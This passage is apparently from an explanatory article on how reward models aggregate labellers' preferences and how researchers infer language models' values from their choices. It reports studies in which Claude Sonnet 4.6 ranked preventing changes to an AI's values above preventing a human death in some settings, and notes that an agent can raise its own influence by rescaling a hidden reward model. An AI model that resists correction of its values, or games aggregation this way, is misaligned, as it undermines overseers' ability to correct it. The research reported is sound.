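Average welfare depends on the plain average of dᵢ. The fitted reward instead multiplies each person's utility difference by that person's precision.

If we divide the utility differences in the example by 10, the approximation gives a fitted gap of 0.075 in favour of A, and the exact gap is 0.074. At the original size, the approximation gives 0.75, but the exact gap is only 0.27. The logistic curve flattens for large differences, so the careful group has less extra influence than the approximation implies. The direction is still right because the curve is symmetric. When two equal groups prefer opposite options, the pooled labels always favour the option preferred by the group with the larger value of h × utility difference. In the example, the hurried group would have to prefer B by more than 3 before the pooled labels favoured B.

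Unequal precision does not always cause a problem. The average of hᵢ × dᵢ equals average precision times the average utility difference, plus the covariance of precision and utility difference. In the example, the average is 2 × (−0.25) + 1.25 = 0.75. If precision were unrelated to what people want, the covariance would be zero and, for small differences, the fitted reward would rank A and B correctly. The ranking can go wrong when precision and preferences are related. For example, people reading in a second language might choose less consistently and also prefer simple wording more strongly. The fitted reward would then give that preference too little weight.

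Nobody chooses these weights on ethical grounds. A person's precision can depend on how much time they have, how tired they are and how well they know the subject, none of which measures how much they stand to gain. Giving precise labellers more weight would make sense if everyone wanted the same thing, because their labels contain less error, but when people want different things it makes the precise labellers' welfare count for more. Developers who screen out inconsistent labellers to improve data quality strengthen this effect by giving those people no weight.

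To correct the weights, a developer would need to know who gave each label and how precise that person or group is. The developer could then fit a separate reward for each group, divide it by the group's h and average the results. In the example, the group rewards favour A by 3 and B by 1.5. Dividing by 3 and 1 gives utility differences of 1 and −1.5, whose average correctly favours B. A simpler method weights each label by 1/h, which reduces A's share of the example's labels to 37.5 per cent. This method can do worse when utility differences are larger, and it needs more data because it gives the most weight to the least reliable labels.

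Measuring h for each group is harder. Gölz and colleagues observe that if one person compared the same pairs many times, the choices would reveal that person's utilities up to a constant. This relies on assuming the same precision for everyone. When precision varies, repeated choices reveal only hᵢ × uᵢ, which is 3 in favour of A for the careful group and 1.5 in favour of B for the hurried one. The same values would arise if both groups had h = 1 and utility differences of 3 and −1.5, in which case A really would be better on average.

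A convention could fix the scale, for example by setting each group's favourite response to 1 and its least favourite to 0. In the two-response example, that would produce a tie, because both groups would be treated as having the same amount at stake. Calibration tasks could measure each group's precision, but someone would still have to decide that a unit of assigned reward means the same to everyone.

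### Agents with separate KL coefficients

In standard training, κ cannot change how much one person counts relative to another, because a single κ divides a reward that already combines everyone's labels. *Aggregation Rules Induced by KL-Regularised Preference Dynamics on Networks* (Vojnović, 2026) analyses a setting where κ can change this, in which several agents, each with its own reward and κ, train repeatedly while observing one another's policies. The agents might be models at institutions that cannot share their data.

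In each round, an agent takes a weighted geometric mean of the current policies of the agents it observes, which can include itself. It uses the result as its reference and moves to the KL-tilted policy for its own reward. Its new log-probabilities are therefore an average of the observed log-probabilities plus its reward divided by its κ, apart from a normalising constant. Other agents include these log-probabilities in their own averages in the next round, so each agent's contribution spreads and accumulates. Eventually every agent concentrates on the response that maximises

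sum over agents of (attention share / κ) × reward,

provided there is a single such response. An agent's attention share measures how much the network as a whole relies on its policy in the long run.

Suppose one agent has the careful group's fitted reward, which is 3 higher for A than for B, and another has the hurried group's, which is 1.5 higher for B. Each has an attention share of one half. If κ is 1 for both, A wins by 1.5 to 0.75. If the hurried group's agent lowers its κ to 0.25, its contribution rises to 3 and B wins. Changing one agent's κ can therefore reverse the outcome, which no change in κ could do in the single-policy example.

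Because a fitted reward equals h × utility, the weight on each agent's utility is its attention share times h/κ. Setting κ to 3 for the careful group's agent and 1 for the hurried group's would cancel the difference in precision, and B would win by 0.75 to 0.5. But choosing those values requires knowing both precisions. Vojnović also notes that an agent can increase its own weight by rescaling a reward model that only it can see.

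The result assumes that the agents replace their references every round with averages of the policies they observe, and that each agent keeps a fixed reward and reaches its exact optimum. It also assumes that every agent eventually influences every other. If the agents keep their original references instead, no common set of weights emerges. If some agents never update but can influence all the rest, the agents that do update settle on a spread of responses instead of a single one.

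Another version of the model measures quality by how often a response beats the observed agents' current responses. Strong preferences then count for less, because no response can win more than 100 per cent of the time. In one example, a central agent with a quarter of the attention prefers one response by 6, and two others with three eighths each prefer another by 1. With fixed rewards, the central agent's preferred response wins by a weighted total of 1.5 to 0.75. With quality measured by comparisons, the response preferred by the other two wins. κ still affects the weights, but reward size matters only through the win rates.

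Vojnović tested the fixed-reward rule with three copies of a small language model, each trained on human ratings of a different quality of the responses. In one run, the central agent had the smallest attention share but a κ of 0.25, compared with 1 for the others. In another, all three had a κ of 1 and the central agent had 70 per cent of the attention. On prompts where the weighted and unweighted sums of rewards favoured different responses, the agents' combined policy after 25 rounds favoured the predicted response 94 per cent of the time in the first run and 93 per cent in the second.

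The rule still worked when its assumptions were somewhat violated, since the models reached their optimum only approximately and used the same parameters for every prompt. The test tracked the probabilities of two given responses to each prompt and did not cover the text the models would generate freely.

### Values inferred from a language model's choices

Researchers also try to infer what language models value from the choices the models make. The fitted utilities and precision then describe the model, not the people who labelled its training data, but the same ambiguity of scale remains.

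In the best-known example, *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 language models to choose between pairs drawn from 500 possible states of the world. They presented each pair in both orders and fitted an average utility and a level of random variation to each outcome, using a normal distribution instead of the logit. Multiplying all the utilities and levels of variation by the same positive number would leave the predicted choices unchanged.

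In a further experiment, they estimated how the models trade off lives in different countries. They reported that GPT-4o would exchange roughly 10 American lives for 1 Japanese life. To calculate such rates, they fitted a curve for each country,

utility of N lives = a × ln(N) + b,

and found the numbers of lives at which the utilities are equal. Rescaling every utility does not change where two utilities are equal, so the exchange rate survives the ambiguity of scale. It is a legitimate summary of where GPT-4o's choices would balance, if the curve fits and the choices are stable.

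The exchange rate does not show how strong the preference is. If the curves for both countries have the same slope, a, a rate of 10 to 1 means that one Japanese life has a utility a × ln(10), or about 2.3a, higher than one American life. At that same rate, the model would choose the Japanese life 59 per cent of the time if a is one tenth of the random variation in a comparison, and 99 per cent of the time if a equals the random variation. Even a 99 per cent choice could come from a small difference in utility if the random variation is also small.

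Mazeika and colleagues also found that more capable models chose more decisively and that the largest rarely made circular choices, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. The rarity of such cycles supports the claim that these models have a consistent order of preference. The greater decisiveness is harder to interpret, because it could come from either higher precision or stronger preferences.

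GPT-4o's choices alone cannot show whether the exchange rate came from preference training or from the model's earlier training. To separate the two, a researcher would need to ask the reference model the same questions and subtract its log-odds from GPT-4o's. Even then, the result would reflect the reward used in training, which may generalise badly to questions about trading lives. The exchange rate is evidence of a troubling pattern in GPT-4o's choices, but it doesn't estimate how much anyone's life is worth to them or what the labellers believed.

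Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, address the problem of scale directly. They require the sizes of a model's weights on money, equality and the environment to add up to 1, because their overall scale would otherwise be confounded with precision. They also allow for other explanations of a choice, since a small contribution to a shared fund could mean that the model puts little weight on its partner's interests or that it plans only one round ahead. The preferences they estimated from standard economic questionnaires did not consistently predict the models' behaviour in games where several motives conflict.

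A known unit can also fix the scale. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) asked twelve models to choose between investments with stated returns and risks. They measured utility in percentage points of expected return, so that risk aversion became the amount of return a model would give up to avoid risk. This is a ratio, and a change in precision cancels out of it. Risk aversion varied by a factor of nearly 4 across the models, while the number that converts utility into log-odds varied by a factor of almost 40. (They call this number κ, but it plays the role of h.)

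One of their example questions offers a choice between an investment with a 5 per cent return and a standard deviation of 10 per cent, and one with a 12 per cent return and a standard deviation of 20 per cent. Their estimates imply that, without any bias towards the first or second option, Gemma 4 would choose the higher return more than 99.9 per cent of the time and the smaller Llama 3.1 model only about 53 per cent of the time. In units of return, the Llama model prefers the riskier investment by about 3.2 points, compared with 5.3 for Gemma 4, even though its choices look almost indifferent. Most of the difference between the two models' choices therefore comes from precision.

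Buchanan and Foster found that the models' rankings were more stable than the strength of their preferences. All twelve favoured investments with both higher returns and lower risk than the alternative. Yet adding a clearly inferior third investment changed the odds between the original two, often by a lot. This weakens any estimate that relies on the size of the log-odds, including estimates of ratios.

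The task a model is given also affects its choices. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, asked five models to choose among 50 outcomes with no stated task or while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The order of the outcomes hardly changed, with an average rank correlation of 0.96 between settings. But for the median pair of outcomes, the highest exchange rate across the five settings was 2.47 times the lowest. For six of seven world regions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing changes to an AI's values above preventing one death there when it was writing a school essay. With no stated task, it did so for none of the regions.

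The researchers' exchange rates divide one utility by another, with the utility of "no change" set to zero. Each rate is therefore a ratio of utility differences, so a change in precision alone would not affect it. The shifts in these rates could come from changes in the model's utilities or from the task's effect on what the reference model would have written. Some of the variation is probably estimation error, because a ratio becomes unstable when the outcome in the denominator is barely better than no change, and comparing the highest of five estimates with the lowest exaggerates random differences. When the researchers used a large sum of money as the denominator, the rates for human lives still varied by a factor of about 1.9.

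A fitted utility may also fail to predict what a model does outside the choice task. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, estimated the preferences of seven models, and the fitted utilities correctly predicted 94.4 per cent of held-out choices. They then gave the models writing and translation tasks, telling them that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the work won a competition. Work done for an outcome the model ranked high beat work done for one it ranked low in 51.2 per cent of comparisons, which is indistinguishable from chance.

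The models could produce better work. When the prompt stressed the need for effort, their work won 76.8 per cent of comparisons with work from the ordinary prompt. The sponsor's cause also had some effect, since the models produced worse work when the prize would fund something harmful. Language models judged all the work, and the prizes were hypothetical, so the experiment does not rule out an effect in other settings. But it shows that a utility scale can predict a model's choices accurately without measuring how hard the model will work for an outcome.
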